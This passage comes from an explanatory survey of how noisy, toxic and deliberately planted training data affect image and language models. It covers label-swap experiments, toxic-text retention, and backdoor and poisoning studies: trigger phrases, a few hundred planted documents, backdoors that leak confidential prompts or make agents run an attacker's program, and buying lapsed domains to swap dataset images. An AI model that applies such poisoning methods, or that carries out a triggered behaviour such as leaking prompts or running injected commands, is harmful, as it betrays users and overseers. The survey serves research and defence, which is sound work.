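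After training, the researchers froze each image encoder and fitted a linear classifier to its vectors, a procedure called linear probing. They did this for 14 tasks, such as recognising flowers, car models, textures and land use in satellite images. They call these tasks in-domain because the classifier's training and test pictures come from the same distribution, even though satellite images look very different from ImageNet photographs. For out-of-distribution tests, they fitted the classifier on photographs or sketches from DomainNet, which shows 345 kinds of object in several styles, and tested it on the other styles, including paintings and clip art. They also fitted classifiers for the CLIP models on ImageNet and tested them on six of its companion sets.

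On the in-domain tasks, models trained with 5% or 10% added noise did better than models trained with none, but higher levels made them worse. On the shifted tests, accuracy fell at 5% noise and kept falling as noise increased. In the DomainNet tests, the models with 5% noise did better on new pictures in the style used for fitting and worse on the other styles. This pattern implies that the models lost effective robustness as well as accuracy on the shifted tests. Chen and colleagues did not calculate how much effective robustness was lost, so it is harder to say how much of the decline at 20% or 30% noise reflects a worse model overall.

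The table shows some of the effect sizes. The last two columns come from a version of the in-domain test that uses a small neural network instead of the linear classifier.

| Noise added | ImageNet accuracy, trained on labels | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy, CLIP | Average on 14 tasks, trained on labels | Average on 14 tasks, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.96% | 32.64% | 73.96% | 66.11% |
| 5% | 79.18% | 30.86% | 73.97% | 66.19% |
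| 10% | 78.61% | 29.54% | 73.13% | 65.93% |
| 20% | 76.27% | 27.72% | not given | not given |
| 30% | 73.11% | 26.53% | not given | not given |

With the small network, 5% noise raised the in-domain average by less than a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. The main evidence for a real benefit comes from linear probing, where a model with 5% or 10% noise beat the clean one on all 14 tasks. Noise never helped on ImageNet itself. Chen and colleagues describe even 5% noise as drastically harmful on the shifted tests, but they plot those averages without tabulating them.

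### An explanation from the geometry of the image vectors

To explain both effects, Chen and colleagues examined how the image vectors are arranged. Stacking the vectors for *M* test images, each with *D* entries, gives an *M* × *D* matrix *F*. Singular value decomposition finds *D* perpendicular directions and a number for each, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_*D*, that measures how strongly the vectors extend along it. The vectors lie mostly along one direction if σ₁ is much larger than the rest, and spread across many directions if the values are similar.

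Write *p_i* = σ_*i* / Σ_*j* σ_*j* for the share of the *i*-th singular value in the total. The two measures in the study are singular value entropy (SVE) and the largest singular value ratio (LSVR):

SVE = −Σ_*i* *p_i* log *p_i*

LSVR = −log *p*₁ = −log(σ₁ / Σ_*j* σ_*j*)

For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the SVE is 0.64 and the LSVR is 0.22. If noise flattened the values to 5, 3 and 2, the SVE would rise to 1.03 and the LSVR to 0.69. Despite its name, the LSVR rises when the largest value's share shrinks, because its definition includes a minus sign. The statement in one of the paper's figure captions that the LSVR drops as noise increases conflicts with both this definition and the main text, which describe a rise.

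In the trained models, noise flattened the singular values. Chen and colleagues suggest that the encoder uses additional directions to fit the false labels. At low noise, some of these directions give a new classifier useful distinctions, which would explain the in-domain gain. At higher noise, more of them encode memorised errors. To explain the shifted tests, they rely on earlier work linking the largest singular values to what transfers between distributions. A smaller share for σ₁ would then worsen performance on unfamiliar styles.

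This account fits the results, but SVE keeps rising while in-domain accuracy first improves and then declines. SVE alone therefore can't separate useful distinctions from memorised errors.

NMTune, a tuning method from the same study, provides a partial test of this account. It places a small network on top of the frozen encoder and trains it with three additional loss terms. The first keeps the new vectors close to the old ones, the second discourages different entries of a vector from carrying the same information, and the third increases the share of σ₁. With only the second term, which should raise SVE, the models trained without added noise did best on the in-domain tasks. The ImageNet models averaged 74.41% without noise, 74.20% with 5% and 73.98% with 10%. This is what the account predicts, because noise should not help once the clean model's vectors have been spread out by other means.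 With all three terms, however, the CLIP model with 5% noise was again slightly ahead of the clean one, at 67.44% against 67.34%.

NMTune also improved large models trained on real web data. For a CLIP model trained on 2 billion LAION pairs, average accuracy on DomainNet rose from 66.9% with a linear classifier to 70.5% with NMTune. A small network without NMTune's extra terms reached 69.5%. Nobody has a clean copy of LAION for comparison, so the improvement does not show that noise caused the lower accuracy.

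### Larger models and further training

*Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) extended the experiments to ViT-B-16, a vision transformer trained either on ImageNet labels or on 27 million image-text pairs. Slight noise again helped in-domain performance, while any noise hurt out-of-distribution performance. With 30% of the labels wrong, the transformer's ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.7% to 68.1%, a loss of 10.6 points compared with 6.9 for the ResNet-50. With swapped captions the losses were closer, at 6.9 and 6.1 points, although the two CLIP models were trained on different amounts of data.

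Linear probing leaves the encoder unchanged, so the extension also tested whether further training repairs the damage. With LoRA, which trains small added modules inside an otherwise frozen network, the differences between models trained on clean and noisy data shrank. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, reduced them further. The differences were no longer prominent for the ResNet-50, but a significant gap remained for the transformer. The harm from noisy training data depends partly on how someone uses the model afterwards, and is greatest when they use its image vectors unchanged.

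Another test restricted the noise to ImageNet classes whose names matched classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images. Slight noise still helped on unrelated in-domain tasks. On related tasks, performance began to decline at a lower noise level, and accuracy on DomainNet fell throughout. The extension also used the noisy ResNet-50 encoders to locate and outline objects in photographs. With one common detection method, average precision was 38.5 without noise, 38.6 with 5% or 10% noise, and 37.9 with 30%. These photographs involved no distribution shift, so the detection results do not measure out-of-distribution robustness.

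### Why web-trained models can be robust all the same

Models trained on sloppily captioned web data are more robust than ImageNet models because a varied set of images can raise robustness by more than its bad captions lower it. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of mismatches by keeping the images fixed and changing only which caption or label went with each one. A comparison between CLIP and an ImageNet model also changes the images, and their distribution is the main source of CLIP's advantage.

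Fang and colleagues' finding that simpler captions did not improve effective robustness is also compatible with this. Most of the original texts in that experiment already named the right class, so replacing them mainly removed extra words, whereas Chen and colleagues introduced false pairings. Chen and colleagues also point out that CLIP needed 2 billion LAION pairs to match the performance it reached on OpenAI's 400 million more carefully prepared ones. Noise may partly explain this, but the two datasets contain different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

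Random swaps also differ from the mismatches that occur naturally on the web. When 30% of ImageNet's labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other 999 classes, 70% of the pictures in a class still have the right label, and each wrong label appears on about 0.03% of them. The correct label remains by far the most common, and the errors largely cancel out. Web errors can follow a pattern. Travellers may caption pictures of many different things with the name of the same city, and a shop may reuse one description for several products. Such repeated errors could teach a model a false association that random swaps would not. But a file name used as a caption contains little information and may do less harm than a fluent description of the wrong picture.

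The experiments therefore show that random errors reduce robustness in datasets of up to 27 million pairs, but they don't measure how much the noise in a real scrape affects it. If natural mismatches have the same effect, filtering them out should improve robustness, provided the filter doesn't also remove unusual images.

### Random tokens in language-model training

Text has no separate label that could be wrong, because a language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. The nearest equivalent to a random label is gibberish, which web crawls contain because of decoding errors and neglected websites. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-sized models (124 million parameters) on the web corpus OpenWebText. They added random tokens amounting to 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, and made about 100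 of the tokens more frequent to imitate real gibberish.

The damage was small. On clean text from the same corpus, 5% noise raised the prediction loss by about 0.2%, and 20% noise raised it by about 1%. Ru and colleagues explain this by assuming that clean and random text never share the same preceding tokens. If α is the share of noise, the loss on the mixture then splits into two parts:

loss(mixture) = α · loss(noise) + (1 − α) · loss(clean)

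A model can use the preceding tokens to distinguish gibberish from ordinary text, so its predictions on gibberish need not affect its predictions on ordinary text. Random tokens also contain little to learn, so sacrificing accuracy on clean text would do little to improve predictions on the noise. Ru and colleagues prove that below a certain noise share, no such sacrifice lowers the total loss. From the same analysis, they predict that noise with an easier pattern should do less damage to the clean loss, and a test with tokens clustered in a narrow range of the vocabulary confirmed this.

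The argument does not apply to the image experiments. A mislabelled photograph of a dog looks just like a correctly labelled one, so the model has no visual cue for treating it differently. This may be why false labels seem to do more harm than gibberish, though prediction loss and classification accuracy are not directly comparable.

One result from this study concerns distribution shift. The models trained with random noise had a lower loss than the clean model on text from Wikipedia and the preprint server arXiv, but a higher loss on OpenWebText. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for images. Ru and colleagues suggest that noise might improve robustness, but they call the result counterintuitive and say it needs further investigation. The models were small and were compared on prediction loss, so the result is weak evidence that noise helps language models on unfamiliar tasks.

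The classification results from Ru and colleagues don't add evidence either way. Across four tasks, average accuracy with a linear classifier was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3% for the model with 20% random noise. They warn that noise can harm such tasks, but the drop they cite comes from the clustered tokens, which lowered the average to 69.8%. That drop disappeared when the classifier was a small network.

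### Toxic text that makes later correction easier

Unlike gibberish and false captions, toxic text is a real part of human language, but builders of text corpora often filter it out. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of keeping it. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned web corpus. They added varying numbers of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, which made up 0% to 25% of the data.

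Raising the share of 4chan text, up to 20%, made the untreated model's output more toxic. It also made toxicity easier to recognise in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Li and colleagues explain this through entanglement. Assuming each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, a concept's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's. In a tiny model with 12 features and four dimensions, rare features became less entangled as they appeared more often in training. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction it also uses for other concepts, so suppressing toxicity would damage those too.

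The correction method they tested most closely, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, along with the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better in each column.

| Training data | Intervention | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
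|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

With weak intervention, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, at nearly the same loss. The advantage was less consistent with stronger intervention. At a loss of about 2.85, compared with the clean model with strong intervention, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

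The benefit also depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, reduced the ToxiGen score to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one with 10% 4chan text. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the scores were 39.3 and 37.6. A moderate amount of 4chan text also improved results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the 4chan text was added to a fixed amount of clean text, so these models were trained on more text in total, which could account for some of that gain.

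None of these measurements covers out-of-distribution robustness. The closest is a test of resistance to adversarial prompts, which is separate from accuracy under natural shifts. It used 200 prompts that an algorithm had optimised to make the model produce harmful answers. Without intervention, the prompts succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong intervention, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 prompts between the two models.

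Li and colleagues also cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. As with CLIP and sketches, the likely explanation is that a model handles a kind of material better after seeing it in training. This is a reason to keep unpleasant but genuine text under some conditions, but not to keep false captions.

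## How a few planted examples change a model

When Chen and colleagues swapped 5% of the captions in YFCC, about 750,000, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than two percentage points. Carlini and Terzis could change how a CLIP model classified a chosen photograph by adding three image-caption pairs to a set of 3 million. Random errors largely cancel out, but planted pairs all repeat the same error, in a place where the clean data contain little to contradict it.

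### How planted captions move an image's vector

For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis paired the chosen photograph *x*′ with a set of captions suited to a wrong class, such as "basketball":

*P* = { (*x*′, *c*) : *c* in the caption set }

One way to find such captions was to search the existing training set for text containing the class name. Some fit badly, such as a caption about a basketball hoop on a rural house, but most fit well enough for the attack to work.

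The captions have to vary because CLIP has separate encoders for images and text. Training can raise the similarity between the photograph and its caption by moving the photograph's vector, the caption's vector, or both. The attacker wants the photograph's vector to move. If only the captions' vectors moved, the photograph's would stay near those of similar photographs, and a classifier that uses only the image encoder would probably still label the photograph correctly.

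Training can lower the loss on a planted photograph and its caption by moving either vector toward the other, but moving the photograph's vector is simpler when the photograph is paired with many captions. In an invented two-dimensional example, the photograph's vector points to 0° and the vectors of ten basketball captions point between 80° and 100°. Turning the photograph's vector to 90° brings it within 10° of all ten. Leaving it at 0° would require turning each caption's vector by at least 80°, away from the real basketball pictures that also go with that caption.

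For a backdoor, many patched pictures take the place of the single photograph:

*P* = { (*xᵢ* ⊕ patch, *c*) : *c* in the caption set, *xᵢ* from a set of ordinary images }

Here ⊕ means laying the patch over the picture. The pictures otherwise have little in common, so the patch is the only reliable sign of the attacker's class. The standard patch in these experiments was 16 × 16 pixels on a 224 × 224 image, about half a percent of the area.

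### Three pairs in 3 million

Carlini and Terzis tested both attacks on a 3-million-pair version of Conceptual Captions, and also tested the targeted attack on the 15 million pairs of YFCC. They trained every model for 30 passes over the data, using CLIP's standard ResNet-50 image encoder. For each targeted attack, they picked a photograph and an ImageNet class at random and planted between 1 and 512 pairs. They trained 32 models and counted how often the photograph was classified as the chosen class.

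With three planted pairs in Conceptual Captions, zero-shot classification gave the attacker's class 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. With 15 planted pairs in YFCC, which is the same poison rate of 0.0001%, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis conclude from the second figure that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison, but the attack on it succeeded half as often with five times as many planted pairs. The two datasets differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't show why the attack on YFCC was harder.

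A backdoor needs more planted examples than an attack on a single picture, because the model has to learn a pattern that holds across pictures. With 300 planted pairs in 3 million, or 0.01%, the backdoor succeeded about half the time in zero-shot classification. A model can hold several targeted attacks at once, but each model in these experiments had only one backdoor, so every setting required 32 new models, and the backdoor tests took about 10,000 GPU hours.

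None of the attacked models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on clean images. With targeted poisoning, a classifier fitted to the image vectors failed exactly when zero-shot classification failed. But a backdoor could fool zero-shot classification without fooling the fitted classifier, and Carlini and Terzis leave open why this happens.

Earlier backdoor attacks on ordinary classifiers needed to control about 1% of the training data on average. Those attacks were harder because they kept the labels correct, so that a person who checked the planted pictures would find nothing wrong. When nobody reviews the scraped data, an attacker can write a false caption. Part of the hundredfold difference in poison rate may therefore come from the lack of review rather than from contrastive training.

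### Why clean data does not dilute the poison

One might expect a planted pair to lose its influence as the clean data grow. Its share of the dataset does shrink, but training on a larger dataset also takes more steps. Suppose the training set has *n* pairs, *k* of them planted, and training makes *E* passes over it in batches of *B* pairs. There are *En*/*B* batches, and each contains *kB*/*n* planted pairs on average. Over the whole run, the number of times the model trains on a planted pair is

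(*E* · *n* / *B*) × (*k* · *B* / *n*) = *E* · *k*

and the size of the dataset cancels out. With the 30 passes and batches of 1,024 pairs that Carlini and Terzis used, 300 planted pairs produce 9,000 such encounters in any dataset. In a set of 50,000 pairs, each batch contains about six planted pairs. In a set of 3 million, one arrives about every ten batches.

Clean pairs seen between these encounters are unlikely to undo the effect, because a clean pair mainly corrects how the model handles similar pictures, and no clean picture contains the patch. A larger set of clean pictures adds more examples of dogs and basketballs but still none of the patch.

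Carlini and Terzis tested this by shrinking the dataset, since they couldn't afford to enlarge it. To save computation they replaced the success rate with a score for how similar the image encoder finds two pictures that both carry the patch:

*z* = (average similarity of patched pairs − average similarity of ordinary pairs) / standard deviation for ordinary pairs

In the example they plot, two unrelated pictures have a similarity of about 0.1, and two patched pictures have a similarity of about 0.78. They describe this gap as five standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance instead, which doesn't match these numbers. The model is more likely to give two images the same class the more similar they are, so a high score indicates a working backdoor, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds.

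With 300 planted pairs, the score stayed almost constant as the training set grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs and the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 planted pairs, it stayed steady up to 1 million pairs, then declined at 2 million and 3 million. Clean data can therefore weaken a backdoor when there are few enough planted examples. In the 3-million set with 75 planted pairs, one appears only about every 39 batches, so the encoder may partly lose the association before the next one. Carlini and Terzis didn't test this explanation. Each score came from eight models, and the largest set was less than a hundredth the size of CLIP's training set.

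### A near-constant number in language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested language models over a wider range of sizes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They repeated each setup with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 72 models.

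The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each planted document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the text that the model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

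The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The number needed did not noticeably increase as models and datasets grew. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after similar numbers of planted documents. This was clearest in the runs with 500.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. This is a poison rate of 0.007% in the smallest training set, which had 6 billion tokens, and 0.00016% in the largest, which had 260 billion, about 43 times lower. The table compares this attack with one in which the attacker must control a fixed 0.1% of the training data, as earlier work assumed. The token counts for the 2- and 7-billion-parameter models follow from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

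| Model | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

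If an attack takes 250 documents regardless of how large the training set is, it becomes easier as training sets grow, because there are more places to plant them. Larger models would be safer if attackers needed a fixed share of the training data, because planting 155,000 documents is much harder than planting 3,600.

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on. They also took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of its original training, and trained each on planted text alone with the same learning rate. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, and the last copy was no more resistant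 than the first, despite having trained on four times as much clean text.

Four Pythia batches contain about 4,100 sequences, far more than 250. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of successive training steps containing planted text also matters, so planted examples are less effective packed into one batch than spread out. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour, with planted documents scattered at random.

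The pattern held when they planted examples in fine-tuning data. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. A formula fitted to these runs gives the success rate for *β* planted examples in a set of *n*:

success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Under this formula, enlarging the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of planted examples needed for any given success rate by only about three. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one summarizes the measured range and may not hold outside it. In a language-switching test with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of planted examples needed for 80% success from 20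 to 90.

These experiments cover only simple behaviours with low stakes. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching because both are easy to measure in a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. They say more complex behaviours may need more data. Their largest training set was also small by current standards. In Olmo 3's training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, 250 such documents would make up about 0.000007% of the data, and nobody has shown that they would still work there.

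The 2026 pretraining experiments described below extend the work to other behaviours and later training stages, but their largest models have only 1.3 and 4 billion parameters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how poisoning scales across four model sizes, but its scaling plots show performance on clean text, not whether a trigger works. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests instruction-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters and finds no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability, but doesn't repeat the pretraining experiment. The evidence for the near-constant number therefore still comes mainly from the 72 models from 2025.

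### What later training removes

Developers usually train a language model further between pretraining and release. They first train it on example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning) and then often train it to make better answers more likely than worse ones. Poisoned web text would matter less if these stages erased planted behaviour.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens planted. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, using only clean data. They tried four attacks:

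- Gibberish after a trigger survived, and the trigger produced it for up to 100% of prompts.
- Repeating the user's confidential prompt after a trigger also survived. In models above a billion parameters, it leaked more of the prompt than a handwritten request to an unpoisoned model did.
- Planted preferences needed no trigger. They concerned 50 product comparisons, such as HP against Epson printers, and 50 factual ones, such as whether California is larger than Texas. The models still leaned towards the planted answer after fine-tuning.
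- Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger did not measurably survive.

The safety classifier found no consistent increase in harmful answers, but the trigger still changed the models' behaviour and often made them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the data normally used for this kind of model, may have been too weak to give coherent harmful answers.

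For the gibberish attack, they also gradually lowered the poison rate. The attack still clearly survived at 0.001%, which is a million tokens in this dataset. Because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment can't show whether the attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of poisoned tokens. It does cover the stages that Souly and colleagues left out of their main experiment.

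Planted preferences held up much less well in a later study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, adding short questions and answers that favoured one of two companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. These imitated comments an attacker might post on other people's web pages. To test a model, the researchers compared the probability it gave to a new sentence favouring the attacker's choice and to the same sentence with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference.

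The unpoisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 52.5%. Planted examples raised the score by 11.2 points at a poison rate of 0.001%, by 18.7 at 0.01% and by 19.0 at 0.1%. After supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations, the remaining shifts were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. These are small compared with the variation among the fine-tuned unpoisoned models, which scored between 51.3% and 56.5% across the five sizes.

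These results also allow a rough check on whether the number of planted tokens matters more than their share. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share means more planted tokens in a larger model's training data. The token counts in the table are calculated from that ratio.

| Model | Poison rate | Planted tokens, approximate | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
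|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.52 million | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |

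Before fine-tuning, models trained on similar numbers of planted tokens shift by similar amounts, even when their poison rates differ by a factor of ten. This agrees with the results for backdoors, although Graf and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test this. How much of the shift remains after fine-tuning depends on model size. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept less than 15%.

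Model size had the opposite effect on a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. This later training used only clean data and ended with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

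The attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest agent, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in text the agent reads, the attack succeeded on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% of prompts. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within a point of unpoisoned ones on standard benchmarks.

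These success rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command. The measure suits an attacker who needs only one success, but it makes rare events look common. For example, if a command appears in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of it appearing at least once in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%.

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, using the rare string and the largest model. The attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 planted documents, a rate of 0.0005%, and on 0.8% of prompts at twenty times that rate. Each figure comes from a single model, and they attribute the lower success at the higher rate to chance. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment did. A similar amount of poison thus reliably produced gibberish before any fine-tuning,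 but only rarely produced a harmful command after it.

Later training may be more likely to remove planted behaviour when its data resemble the situations in which that behaviour appears. Safety training, which includes many harmful requests with refusals, overwrote the backdoor that made models comply with such requests. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the German-switching Pythia to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success fell to almost zero. A command-line agent's clean training data, by contrast, contain no instruction to ignore a particular trigger. This doesn't fully explain why planted preferences survived in one study and mostly faded in the other. The two studies used different fine-tuning data and comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues' models were up to five times as large.

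### Rare real examples and planted ones

Robustness and poisoning may be linked because a web-trained model learns much of what it knows from a small number of examples. If it can learn to recognise an unusual animal from a few pictures, it may learn a planted association in the same way. Removing its ability to learn planted associations might therefore also make it worse at recognising unusual animals.

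The strongest argument that models need to learn from single examples comes from Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). He models the data as a mixture of many kinds of example, a few of them common and most of them rare, which gives the frequencies a long tail. In a finite training set, many kinds appear only once. A model that doesn't fit such an example will probably be wrong about other members of its kind. In simplified form, his result is

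error ≥ best possible error + *τ* × (number of once-seen examples that the model fails to fit)

where *τ* is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared once in training. For long-tailed data, *τ* is on the order of 1/*n* for a training set of *n* examples. As an invented illustration, take a million training images of which 50,000 are the only ones of their kind, and set *τ* to exactly one in a million. A model that fits none of the 50,000 adds about 50,000 / 1,000,000, or 5 percentage points, to its error.

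The learner can't distinguish the valuable examples among these from the errors, because a single picture with an unexpected label may show a rare kind of animal or may be mislabelled. Feldman concludes that a learner close to the best possible accuracy has to fit outliers and wrong labels too. This argument extends to poisoning if we treat a planted example as another rare one. Carlini and Terzis expected their attack to work for related reasons. Models overfit their training data, and CLIP-style models show a larger gap between training and test performance than ordinary classifiers.

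In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Data Poisoning* (2021), Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum linked backdoors to unused capacity, which they measured as "memorisation capacity". This is roughly the number of separate regions outside the clean data where a type of model can give any combination of answers without changing its answers on the clean data. An attacker can plant a backdoor without affecting clean accuracy if this number is positive, but not if it is zero.

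A linear classifier with two inputs illustrates this. Suppose it computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and answers "dog" if the result is positive and "cat" if it is negative. In the clean data, *x*₁ is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and *x*₂ is always 0. With *w*₁ = 1, the classifier is always right on this data, whatever the value of *w*₂. An attacker then plants cats with *x*₂ = 1 and the label "dog". Setting *w*₂ = 2 fits these examples, since −1 + 2 is positive, and doesn't change the output for clean inputs. Adding a million clean examples would not constrain *w*₂, because *x*₂ is 0 in all of them. The same reasoning may explain why extra clean data did so little against the backdoors in CLIP and in language models, although those models are far from linear.

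Feldman's argument concerns the capacity to learn rare examples from the natural data, where similar examples will appear again, while Manoj and Blum's concerns the capacity to fit regions where natural data never occur. In principle, a model could learn every rare animal and still have no spare capacity for a checkerboard patch. Whether a real training method could achieve this depends on whether something separates planted features from rare natural ones, a question relevant to the defences discussed later.

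In some experiments, the two abilities grow together. Carlini and Terzis tested models of different sizes and could never plant a backdoor in one with 1 million parameters. With 5 million parameters, the *z* score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. The larger models were also more accurate. Hu and colleagues likewise suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. But increasing a model's size changes many things at once, and neither experiment measured how well the models handled rare real examples.

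Other results don't show vulnerability rising consistently with model size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to prompt-stealing, but they saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. In the runs by Graf and colleagues, larger models lost more of the planted preference during fine-tuning. If the ability to learn from few examples made models vulnerable in general, we would expect a more uniform trend.

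The connection to out-of-distribution robustness is even weaker. Feldman's result concerns accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the training set, not a shifted one. The examples behind CLIP's success on sketches and paintings were also not rare. In the experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the models that did well were trained on sets containing millions of renditions, whereas a few hundred planted pairs are enough for a backdoor. The closest natural parallel to a planted pair is a near-copy of a test sketch, and such close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage. CLIP's robustness therefore depends mostly on broad coverage, so a defence that made models less sensitive to a handful of examples might reduce it only slightly.

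None of these experiments directly tests whether robustness and vulnerability to poisoning share a cause. A direct test would put equal numbers of planted pairs and examples of a rare real class into one training set. Researchers could then vary something that limits learning from single examples, such as the number of passes over the data, and measure accuracy on the rare class, accuracy on shifted test sets and the attack's success rate. If all three fell together, robustness and vulnerability would share a cause. If the attack failed before accuracy fell, a defender could use the same limit to block the attack without losing accuracy.

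## How outsiders get content into training sets

In the experiments described so far, the researchers added the poisoned examples to the training set themselves. An outsider has to publish them somewhere, and a crawler may never visit the page or a filter may discard it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier research had largely ignored how an attacker would get examples into the dataset. It studies two routes that depend little on chance, because the attacker can find out either which pages a dataset uses or when someone will copy them.

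### Images that change behind a fixed address

Datasets such as LAION-5B list web addresses and captions but don't include the images, because storage costs, copyright and privacy keep their builders from distributing copies. Anyone training on such a dataset downloads the images from the listed addresses, perhaps years later, and gets whatever is there at the time. If someone has replaced an image, the user trains on a picture that the builders never saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

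An attacker can get content into a training set without breaking into a website, by buying a lapsed domain that the dataset links to. Domains lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and a new owner controls every address under the name. In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up all the domains in ten datasets and then checked which of the lapsed ones were for sale. The table shows seven of the datasets. The shares that $1,000 could buy are lower bounds, and the last column is calculated from them.

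| Dataset | Images | On lapsed domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
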